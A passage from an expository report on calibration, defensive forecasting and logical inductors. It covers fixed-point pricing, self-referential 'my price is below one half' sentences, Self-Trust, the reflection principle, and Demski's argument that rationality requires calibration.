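These are the only cases, because a continuous function that is never zero keeps the same sign. When she announces 1, the sceptic is buying at the highest possible price, and when she announces 0, he is selling at the lowest, so he never makes money, even if the weather responds to the forecast. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, credits Leonid Levin with essentially this method in 1976.

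To get calibration, we can choose a sceptic who bets on the forecaster's past errors. For example, let each earlier error $y_i-p_i$ count with weight $1-|p-p_i|$, so that errors at nearby forecasts count most:

$$S(p)=\sum_i (1-|p-p_i|)(y_i-p_i).$$

Suppose it rained after a forecast of 40 percent and stayed dry after a forecast of 70 percent. The errors are 0.6 and $-0.7$, and for $p$ between these two forecasts

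$$S(p)=0.6(1.4-p)-0.7(0.3+p)=0.63-1.3p.$$

This is zero at about 0.485, so her next forecast is 48.5 percent. With a longer record, a program can find the zero by repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give a short proof that such rules work. In this example, it concerns the quantity

$$Q_T=\sum_{i,j\le T}(1-|p_i-p_j|)(y_i-p_i)(y_j-p_j).$$

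Day $t$ adds $2(y_t-p_t)S(p_t)+(y_t-p_t)^2$ to $Q_T$. The choice of $p_t$ ensures that the first term is never positive, and the second is at most 1, so $Q_T\le T$. For any test whose weight changes with the forecast at a bounded rate, the total bias is at most a fixed multiple of $\sqrt{Q_T}$, and therefore of $\sqrt T$. No forecaster can achieve a bound this small with sharp bins.

Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can achieve an error below order $\sqrt T$ on smooth tests either. Their adversary makes rain more likely when it has rained more than the forecaster predicted. Tossing fair coins would not be enough, because she could offset past errors with slightly biased forecasts that add little error. In a game of 10,000 days, an excess of 20 rainy days raises the chance of rain to 65 percent. To offset the excess, she must forecast more than 65 percent, and a smooth test that gives more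 weight to high forecasts will detect the exaggeration. If the excess reaches 34 days, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on, so she can never reduce it.

Continuous tests and randomised forecasts are closely related. Kakade and Foster proved in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* that a deterministic forecaster can pass every test of bounded slope. They also proved that a listener can make the forecasts nearly calibrated in the ordinary sense by rounding them at random. For example, the listener rounds 0.8606 to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise. An adversary who knows the forecast to within a percentage point still can't stop the rounded forecasts from being nearly calibrated.

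### Prices from a fixed point

A logical inductor has to price many sentences at once, and a trader's order for one sentence may depend on the price of another, so halving an interval is no longer enough. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem, which states that every continuous map from a cube of any finite dimension to itself has a fixed point. Let $V$ be a list of prices, and let $T(V)[\varphi]$ be the number of shares of $\varphi$ that the trader buys at those prices, with sales counted as negative. The map adds this number to the price and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

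$$\mathrm{fix}(V)(\varphi)=\max\big(0,\min(1,\;V(\varphi)+T(V)[\varphi])\big).$$

At a fixed point, no price moves. If the trader is buying $\varphi$ there, the price of $\varphi$ must be 1, and if the trader is selling, the price must be 0. Either way, the trade cannot gain in any world. For a single sentence, this is the forecaster's rule above, and Brouwer's theorem reduces to the fact that a continuous function from $[0,1]$ to itself has a fixed point. Oakes's $f$ has no fixed point, so it has to jump.

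The algorithm applies this to its whole mixture of traders. It searches the rational numbers until it finds prices at which the mixture gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world. These gains add up to at most 1 dollar, which is the limit on the mixture's winnings stated in the previous section.

The construction would fail without continuity, because a trader could then buy one share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any price of 50 cents or more. At every price, this trade makes money in some world.

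### "My price today is below one half"

Gödel's diagonal lemma gives sentences $\chi_n$ that are provably equivalent to "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 0.5". Each is true if its price that day is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so the logical inductor is in the position of the forecaster facing Dawid's adversary. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $\mathbb P_n(\chi_n)$ tends to 0.5, a theorem they call Paradox Resistance. If the threshold is instead some other $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, the price tends to $p$.

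We can derive this, and something stronger, from Recurring Calibration. Give each sentence the weight

$$c_n=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{0.5-\mathbb P_n(\chi_n)}{\delta_n}\Big)$$

if its price is below 0.5, and weight 0 otherwise. This is the soft bin for prices below 0.5. Every sentence with a positive weight is true, so the weighted frequency of truth is 100 percent at every stage. If the weights had an infinite sum, Recurring Calibration would require that frequency to converge to at most 50 percent. The sum must therefore be finite. The same argument applies to prices above 0.5, where every weighted sentence is false.

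The width $\delta_n$ may shrink as fast as we like, provided it is quick to write down. If $\delta_n=2^{-n}$, the finite sum implies that the weights eventually stay below 1, so from some day on, the price on day $n$ lies within $2^{-n}$ of 0.5.

If we instead split the sentences sharply at 0.5, every sentence priced below 0.5 is true and every other one is false. Both groups are infinite, because if either were finite, the running frequency of truth would tend to 0 or 1, and Recurring Unbiasedness requires it to keep returning close to 0.5. The logical inductor therefore fails the sharp test as badly as any forecaster facing Dawid's adversary, but detecting the failure eventually requires reading the $n$th price to about $n$ binary digits.

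Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to being asked how likely you think the claim "At ten tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80 percent" is, when a friend will use a brain scanner to check at that time. Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and vice versa, so your probability stays too close to 80 percent for you to tell whether the scan will show it above or below.

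Failing such a fine test may be harmful, because people act on thresholds. Suppose carrying an umbrella costs 1 and getting wet costs 2, so that carrying one is worthwhile when the chance of rain exceeds 50 percent. Defensive forecasts against Dawid's adversary settle near 50 percent. Suppose also that it rains on half the days. A traveller who carries an umbrella exactly when the forecast is 50 percent or more gets wet on every rainy day and carries it on every dry one, at an average cost of 1.5. Always carrying it or never carrying it would cost an average of 1. Foster and Hart's defence of continuous calibration assumes that people switch gradually, for instance by randomising when the forecast is close to their threshold. A traveller who tosses a coin on these days also has an average cost of 1. Continuous tests are enough for people who respond continuously, but when the outcome depends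 on the forecast, a sharp rule can still do worse than ignoring the forecast.

### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Hart suggest calling these methods "backcasting", because they only correct past errors and require no knowledge of the weather. Absurd forecasts can pass a weak enough test. Perdomo and Recht apply the defensive method to a test that compares only the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The resulting rule starts with a forecast of 0 and then repeats the previous day's outcome. Over $T$ days its forecasts add up to the number of rainy days among the first $T-1$, which differs from the number among all $T$ by at most 1. If rainy and dry days alternate, starting with rain, the forecasts are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which are wrong every day even though they are unbiased on average.

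This rule fails the ordinary calibration test, since it rains on all of its 0 percent days, but that test can also miss differences in skill. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) compares two forecasters facing the same alternating weather. One announces 100 percent and 0 percent in turn, always correctly, and the other always announces 50 percent. Both are calibrated, but they have different Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, and it is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement score is the average squared gap between that frequency and the actual outcomes, so it measures how well the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. After any even number of days, the scores are as follows.

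| Forecasts on rainy and dry days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% and 100% (repeating yesterday) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule that repeats yesterday's weather separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly but assigns them the wrong probabilities. This is easily fixed by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that, on every sequence, this lowers the Brier score in the long run by the full calibration score. This kind of recalibration is still incoherent by Dawid's argument, but their result guarantees that it improves the forecasts, a guarantee Dawid did not have.

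Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can also cheat. Suppose she gave 80 percent to 100 claims, of which 70 are true. If she also gives 80 percent to 50 claims she knows are true, 120 of the 150 are true, exactly as forecast. Unbiasedness under every efficient weighting is much harder to fake. If some efficient rule picks out the added claims, a test that counts only those shows a bias of 20 points. Similarly, a test that counts only odd-numbered days exposes the forecaster who always announces 50 percent.

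A logical inductor passes all these tests in the long run, without any built-in knowledge of pi. Checking only whether a tenth of the claims assigned 10 percent probability are true reveals very little about a reasoner's grasp of pi. But a reasoner who stays unbiased under every efficient weighting has not missed any efficient rule that would show up as a lasting bias.

Perdomo and Recht express the value of passing many tests through "outcome indistinguishability", a notion they take from Dwork and colleagues. Let $x$ be whatever is known beforehand apart from the forecast, and let $f(x,p,y)$ be any way of scoring a forecast $p$ against an outcome $y$. Because $y$ is 0 or 1,

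$$f(x,p,y)-\big[p\,f(x,p,1)+(1-p)\,f(x,p,0)\big]=(y-p)\big[f(x,p,1)-f(x,p,0)\big].$$

The left side is the actual score minus its expected value if a coin with chance $p$ had decided the outcome. The right side is the forecast error times a weight. If the forecasts are unbiased under that weight, the average score equals the average we would expect if coins with the announced chances had decided the outcomes. With defensive forecasting, the two averages differ by at most a multiple of $1/\sqrt T$, for every score whose weight is a combination of features that the forecaster chose in advance.

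When every forecast is 50 percent, the Brier score can't distinguish the alternating weather from fair coins, because the weight $(1-p)^2-p^2$ is zero. Counting the rain on odd-numbered days does distinguish them. For a logical inductor, the weight may be any allowed weighting. Recurring Unbiasedness then implies that the weighted average score can't stay at least a fixed margin above or below what coins with the posted chances would give.

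This comparison applies to each sentence separately, so it does not cover patterns across sentences, such as the clusters in the previous section, which independent coin flips would almost never produce.

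## How a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs

Dawid's forecaster is certain of being calibrated because she trusts every forecast she is going to make. If she learned only that her forecast for Friday will be 30 percent, she would already give rain on Friday a probability of 30 percent. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed this as a general requirement, the reflection principle. If $P_n$ is a person's present probability and $P_m$ her probability on some later day, then

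$$P_n\big(A\mid P_m(A)=r\big)=r.$$

*A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) describes the reflection principle as being about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general, so it is not meant to apply to the beliefs someone expects to have while drunk.

The principle is a theorem for a coherent Bayesian who is sure that she will change her beliefs only by conditioning on what she observes. Her probability for $A$ on day $m$ is then her present probability for $A$ given everything she will have observed by that day. Averaging these conditional probabilities over all the observations that would bring her probability for $A$ to $r$ gives $r$. Averaging again over the possible values of $r$ gives the martingale property $P_n(A)=E_n[P_m(A)]$. Dawid's proof uses the same property to show that each day's error has an expectation of zero.

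The rule-of-succession forecaster is an example. After one wet day, she gives rain a probability of 2/3 on both day 2 and day 3. If day 2 is wet, she will raise her probability for day 3 to 3/4, and if it is dry, she will lower it to 1/2. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, is 2/3, so she expects no net change.

### Expecting no net change

A logical inductor also changes its prices by calculating for longer, and this isn't conditioning on an observation. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore need a separate proof that it trusts its later prices.

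They pick the later day with a deferral function $f$, which meets the same conditions as the $f$ in Unbiasedness From Feedback but need not be increasing. The later day could be $n+1$, $2^n$ or something far more distant. The inductor's expectation of an unknown quantity $X$ between 0 and 1 is an average of prices:

$$\mathbb E_n(X)=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathbb P_n(\text{“}X>i/n\text{”}).$$

For example, if the inductor assigns probability 1 on day 10 to $X$ being 0.65, it assigns probability 1 to the first seven of these sentences and 0 to the other three, so its expectation is 0.7. The grid becomes finer every day.

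**No Expected Net Update.** For every deferral function $f$ and every efficiently computable sequence of sentences $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$,

$$\mathbb P_n(\varphi_n)-\mathbb E_n\big(\mathbb P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big)\to 0.$$

Inside the expectation, $\mathbb P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)$ stands for the program that computes the later price, because the inductor cannot yet compute that price. A companion theorem, Expected Future Expectations, replaces the price of $\varphi_n$ with the expectation of any efficiently computable sequence of quantities between 0 and 1.

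Abram Demski gives a betting argument for this property in *Radical Probabilism* (2020). Suppose a reasoner prices $\varphi$ at 60 cents but expects its price on day $m$ to be 50 cents. A bookie sells her a share of $\varphi$ for 60 cents and pays her 50 cents for a certificate that will pay him whatever $\varphi$ costs on day $m$. On day $m$, he uses the payout to buy the share back from her, so he keeps 10 cents regardless of the price.

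In outline, a trader can do the same to a logical inductor whenever such a gap appears. The trader has to recognise day $f(n)$ when it arrives, which is why $f(n)$ must be computable in time polynomial in $f(n)$. It must also wait for the deductive process to prove what the price was, so it keeps only a few bets open at once. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader would still make unlimited profit at bounded risk.

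### From expectation to trust

A person can expect no net change and still have no trust at all. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a person thinks two possibilities, $a$ and $b$, are equally likely. She consults an expert who gives $a$ a probability of 20 percent if $a$ is true and 80 percent if $b$ is true. She expects the expert's probability for $a$ to be 50 percent, the same as her own, but she knows that the expert favours whichever possibility is false.

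To rule this out, we have to look separately at the cases where the later price is high. A third theorem, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, does so with a weight $w_{f(n)}$ between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day $f(n)$:

$$\mathbb E_n\big(X_n\,w_{f(n)}\big)-\mathbb E_n\big(\mathbb E_{f(n)}(X_n)\,w_{f(n)}\big)\to 0.$$

The weight works like one of Dawid's selection rules, except that it is continuous. One such weight is the soft threshold $\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(x>y)$, which rises from 0 at $x=y$ to 1 at $x=y+\delta$. It is a one-sided version of the soft bin.

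**Self-Trust.** Let $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of positive rationals. Let $p_1,p_2,\dots$ be rational probabilities for which an efficient program can produce continuous formulas in the prices up to day $n$. Write $I_n=\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}(\mathbb P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p_n)$, and let $\mathbf 1(\varphi_n)$ be 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\Big[\mathbb E_n\big(\mathbf 1(\varphi_n)\,I_n\big)-p_n\,\mathbb E_n(I_n)\Big]\ge 0.$$

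We can derive this from the previous theorem by taking $X_n=\mathbf 1(\varphi_n)$ and $w_{f(n)}=I_n$. Wherever $I_n$ is positive, the later price is above $p_n$, so the weighted later price is at least $p_nI_n$. We then divide by $\mathbb E_n(I_n)$. Informally, the result is that the inductor's current probability for $\varphi_n$, conditional on its later probability being above 95 percent, is at least about 95 percent.

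Dividing by $\mathbb E_n(I_n)$ preserves the guarantee only if $\mathbb E_n(I_n)$ stays bounded away from zero. If the inductor's expectation of $I_n$ is 0.01, an approximation error of 0.005 in the theorem can lower the conditional probability from 95 percent to 45 percent. The theorem therefore gives no firm guarantee about later beliefs that the inductor considers more and more unlikely.

A trader can profit from violations here too. Suppose $p_n$ is 0.95, a bundle of shares that pays $I_n$ costs 20 cents, and a bundle that pays $I_n$ only if $\varphi_n$ is true costs 15 cents. By Self-Trust the second should cost at least about 19 cents. The trader buys it for 15 cents and sells 0.95 of the first for 19, which leaves it 4 cents ahead. On day $f(n)$ there are three cases:

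- If $\varphi_n$ costs 95 cents or less, both bundles are worthless and the trader keeps its 4 cents.
- If $\varphi_n$ costs 97 cents and $I_n$ is 1, the trader sells a share of $\varphi_n$ for 97 cents, covers it with its bundle and owes 95 cents. It keeps 6 cents.
- If $I_n$ is between 0 and 1, the trader sells $I_n$ shares in the same way and again keeps more than 4 cents.

### "My price on day f(n) will be below one half"

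With a sharp threshold, Self-Trust would be false. Let $\varphi_n$ be provably equivalent to "the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $f(n)$ is below 0.5". This is the paradoxical sentence of the previous section, with a later day in place of the current one. On day $f(n)$, the price will be extremely close to 0.5. The inductor learns to predict this, so by No Expected Net Update the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is also about 0.5. The inductor therefore assigns about equal probability to the later price being just below 0.5 and to its being at least 0.5.

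If the later price of $\varphi_n$ is 0.5 or more, $\varphi_n$ is false. The axioms therefore refute the conjunction "$\varphi_n$ is true and its later price is at least 0.5", and the conjunction's price tends to 0. The inductor is right to violate a sharp version of Self-Trust, which would require the conjunction's price to be at least 0.5 times the probability that the later price is at least 0.5, or about 0.25.

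A soft threshold can't separate later prices just below 0.5 from those just above it. With $p_n=0.49$ and $\delta_n=0.01$, $I_n$ is close to 1 whichever side of 0.5 the later price falls on, and Self-Trust requires only that $\varphi_n$ have a probability of at least about 0.49, which it does. With $p_n=0.5$, $I_n$ and both sides of the inequality are close to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the inductor gives $\varphi_n$ a very low probability conditional on its later price being exactly 0.5, but a probability of roughly 0.5 conditional on that price being extremely close to 0.5.

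The theorem does not cover sharp thresholds because the trader has to sell $I_n$ shares on day $f(n)$. With a sharp threshold, it would sell a whole share at 50 cents and none at a slightly lower price, and traders may not place discontinuous orders.

### Letting the later self decide

Dorst and colleagues argue that the reflection principle is too strict for experts who are unsure of their own opinions. In their example, an expert assigns $a$ a probability of 90 percent when $a$ is true, and assigns $b$ 80 percent when $b$ is true. A person who thinks $a$ and $b$ equally likely should be glad to let this expert place her bets. But if she learns that the expert assigns $a$ 90 percent, she can be certain of $a$, so her probability doesn't match the expert's. A logical inductor is also slightly unsure of its own opinions, since it knows its current prices only to within a margin that shrinks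 over time.

They propose replacing reflection with "total trust". If $E_\pi$ is the person's expectation and $E$ the expert's, it requires, for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

$$E_\pi\big(X\mid E(X)\ge t\big)\ge t.$$

Dorst and colleagues prove that a person has total trust in an expert exactly when, for every decision, she expects the expert's choice to be at least as good as her own. Self-Trust has the same form, but with a soft threshold, an error that vanishes only in the limit, and $X$ restricted to the truth value of a sentence. The restriction matters because they also found cases in which trust about propositions doesn't extend to all quantities. For a logical inductor, it does. If we apply No Expected Net Update under Conditionals to any efficiently computable sequence of quantities between 0 and 1, with a soft threshold on their later expectations, we get a soft version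 of total trust.

Their result about decisions does not fully carry over, as the future-price sentence shows. Suppose the inductor can bet a dollar at even odds for or against $\varphi_n$. If it waits until day $f(n)$ to choose a side, it will bet on $\varphi_n$ when the price is 0.5 or more and against it otherwise, and will lose every time. If it chooses now, it expects to break even.

We can adapt one of their constructions to turn this into a sure loss. On day $n$, a bookie sells the inductor a ticket for 2 cents that pays 2 dollars if $\varphi_n$ is true. The inductor values the ticket at about a dollar, so it buys. On day $f(n)$, the bookie offers a bet that wins 2 dollars if $\varphi_n$ is false and loses 2 dollars if it is true. If the inductor's price for $\varphi_n$ that day is below 0.5, it accepts the bet, $\varphi_n$ is true, and the loss on the bet cancels the ticket's payout.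 If the price is 0.5 or more, it declines, $\varphi_n$ is false, and the ticket is worthless. Either way, the inductor loses 2 cents. The logical induction criterion permits this because a decision that flips at exactly 0.5 is not a continuous trade.

### Is the inductor certain of being calibrated?

Dawid was troubled that a coherent forecaster must give probability one to her own calibration. We can't simply repeat his proof for a logical inductor, because it adds up infinitely many errors that each have an expectation of exactly zero under a single coherent distribution. No Expected Net Update gives only an approximate equality each day, under that day's incoherent prices. Garrabrant and colleagues do not calculate the probability the inductor gives to its own calibration, but we can infer part of the answer from their other theorems.

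For an inductor over Peano arithmetic and one of the weightings in Recurring Unbiasedness, we can define a program for each day $n$ that searches for a later day on which the running bias is within one percentage point of zero. By the theorem, every search succeeds. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if an efficient program can write out a sequence of programs that all halt, the inductor's price on day $n$ for "the $n$th program halts" tends to 1, however long the programs run. So as the days pass, the inductor becomes almost certain that its bias will return to within a point of zero.

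The claim that this will continue forever is a single, stronger sentence. Under the Non-Dogmatism theorem, the price of a sentence tends to 1 only if the axioms prove it, and to 0 only if they refute it. A trader with one dollar enforces this by buying one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. If the price of a sentence that the axioms can't refute tended to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares that might each pay a dollar.

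The calibration theorems assume that the axioms are consistent, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The inductor's limiting probability for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1. For any computable function $g$, the inductor does become almost certain that there is no proof of a contradiction with $g(n)$ or fewer symbols, but this is again a separate claim for each $n$.

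Suppose Peano arithmetic can prove Recurring Unbiasedness once it assumes its own consistency. Then the inductor's limiting probability that it remains unbiased is at least its limiting probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which is above 0. If being unbiased also requires that the axioms never both prove and refute a tested sentence, it implies consistency, because inconsistent axioms prove every sentence. The two claims then have the same limiting probability, and the inductor never becomes certain of its own calibration.

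If a direct calculation settles the tested sentences, as with digits of pi, the claim need not imply that the axioms are consistent. The axioms might then prove the claim, and the inductor would become certain of it. This report does not prove that they can, nor does it prove the supposition about Peano arithmetic.

Dawid's forecaster is certain that she will be calibrated, but this certainty comes from her own prior and may be false. A logical inductor avoids the worst of this problem. It can become certain in the limit that it is calibrated only if its axioms prove it, so that certainty can be mistaken only if the axioms prove something false.

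### Trust without accuracy

A reasoner's trust in its future beliefs is not evidence that they will be accurate. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues describe self-trust as the expectation that one's later beliefs about a hard problem will be more accurate than one's present ones. The rule-of-succession forecaster has this expectation. After one wet day, she expects a squared error of about 0.222 from her present forecast of 2/3 for day 3, and about 0.208 from the forecast she will make after seeing day 2. But if wet and dry days alternate, day 2 is dry and she lowers her forecast to 1/2. Day 3 is then wet, so the revision raises her squared error from 0.111 to 0.25.

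Kadane's dogmatist, who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day, trusts her future forecasts completely. So does a forecaster who treats each day as a fair coin toss and never learns anything. Self-Trust compares the inductor's prices on two different days, so it could hold even if the prices were wrong on both. The calibration theorems compare prices with what the axioms prove, so they are the reason to think the inductor's trust is deserved.

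### Calibration as a requirement of rationality

Demski argues that rationality requires calibration. He builds on Richard Jeffrey's "radical probabilism", which allows a rational person to change her beliefs without conditioning on an observation. Suppose a reasoner assigns a probability of 80 percent to events that happen 90 percent of the time. A bookie can offer her 85 cents for a share that pays a dollar if such an event happens. She thinks this is a good price, but the bookie gains 5 cents a share on average. Demski acknowledges that the bookie risks some money, whereas in a standard betting argument the bookie is sure to win.

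Van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, had required only that calibration be possible. We must be able to imagine further cases, given the same probabilities, in which the frequencies come as close to those probabilities as we like. He proved that this is possible exactly when the probabilities for each case obey the laws of probability. For example, someone who gives 1/5 to rain or snow and 1/3 to snow fails, because snow can't fall on more days than rain or snow does. Van Fraassen lets us imagine the further cases turning out in any way we like, so someone can pass by giving 10 percent to each of the ten possible digits at a distant place in pi, even though she is incoherent by de Finetti's standard.

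Critics of Demski's argument object that it assumes the reasoner would know that she is miscalibrated. Demski rejects the usual betting argument for Bayesian updating because its bookie has to know in advance how the reasoner will update. The calibration bookie seems to have a similar advantage, since he knows that the claims she considers 80 percent likely come true 90 percent of the time. Demski responds by adopting the standard of logical induction, which allows any bookie with an efficient strategy, even one who isn't sure to win.

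I think this is a good answer when there is feedback, because the bookie can then find the error in a record that the reasoner also has. It is weaker when outcomes take too long to arrive, and the theorems also guarantee less in that case, giving a limit point instead of a limit. But the argument doesn't independently support the standard of logical induction, because anyone who accepts that standard has already accepted that a lasting, exploitable bias is irrational.

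A related dispute is whether a logical inductor has beliefs about itself as itself. A sentence about its later prices refers to the inductor only by describing the program that computes those prices, and nothing identifies that program as the inductor's own. The traders that correct its calibration don't rely on such sentences.

Still, the inductor treats its own program differently from others. The trader that enforces Self-Trust has to sell $\varphi_n$ at the same price that the sentence describes. If the sentence described another market, $\varphi_n$ might sell for 97 cents in that market while the trader could get only 40 cents for it in the inductor's own. Demski likewise allows that two rational reasoners may not trust each other at all, except where good feedback brings them into agreement.

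The inductor trusts a computation, so it would trust an exact copy of its program just as much. Self-Trust does not apply to the output of a machine that ran the program incorrectly, just as Demski's rational reasoner would not trust whatever she came to believe after taking a pill that arbitrarily changed her beliefs.
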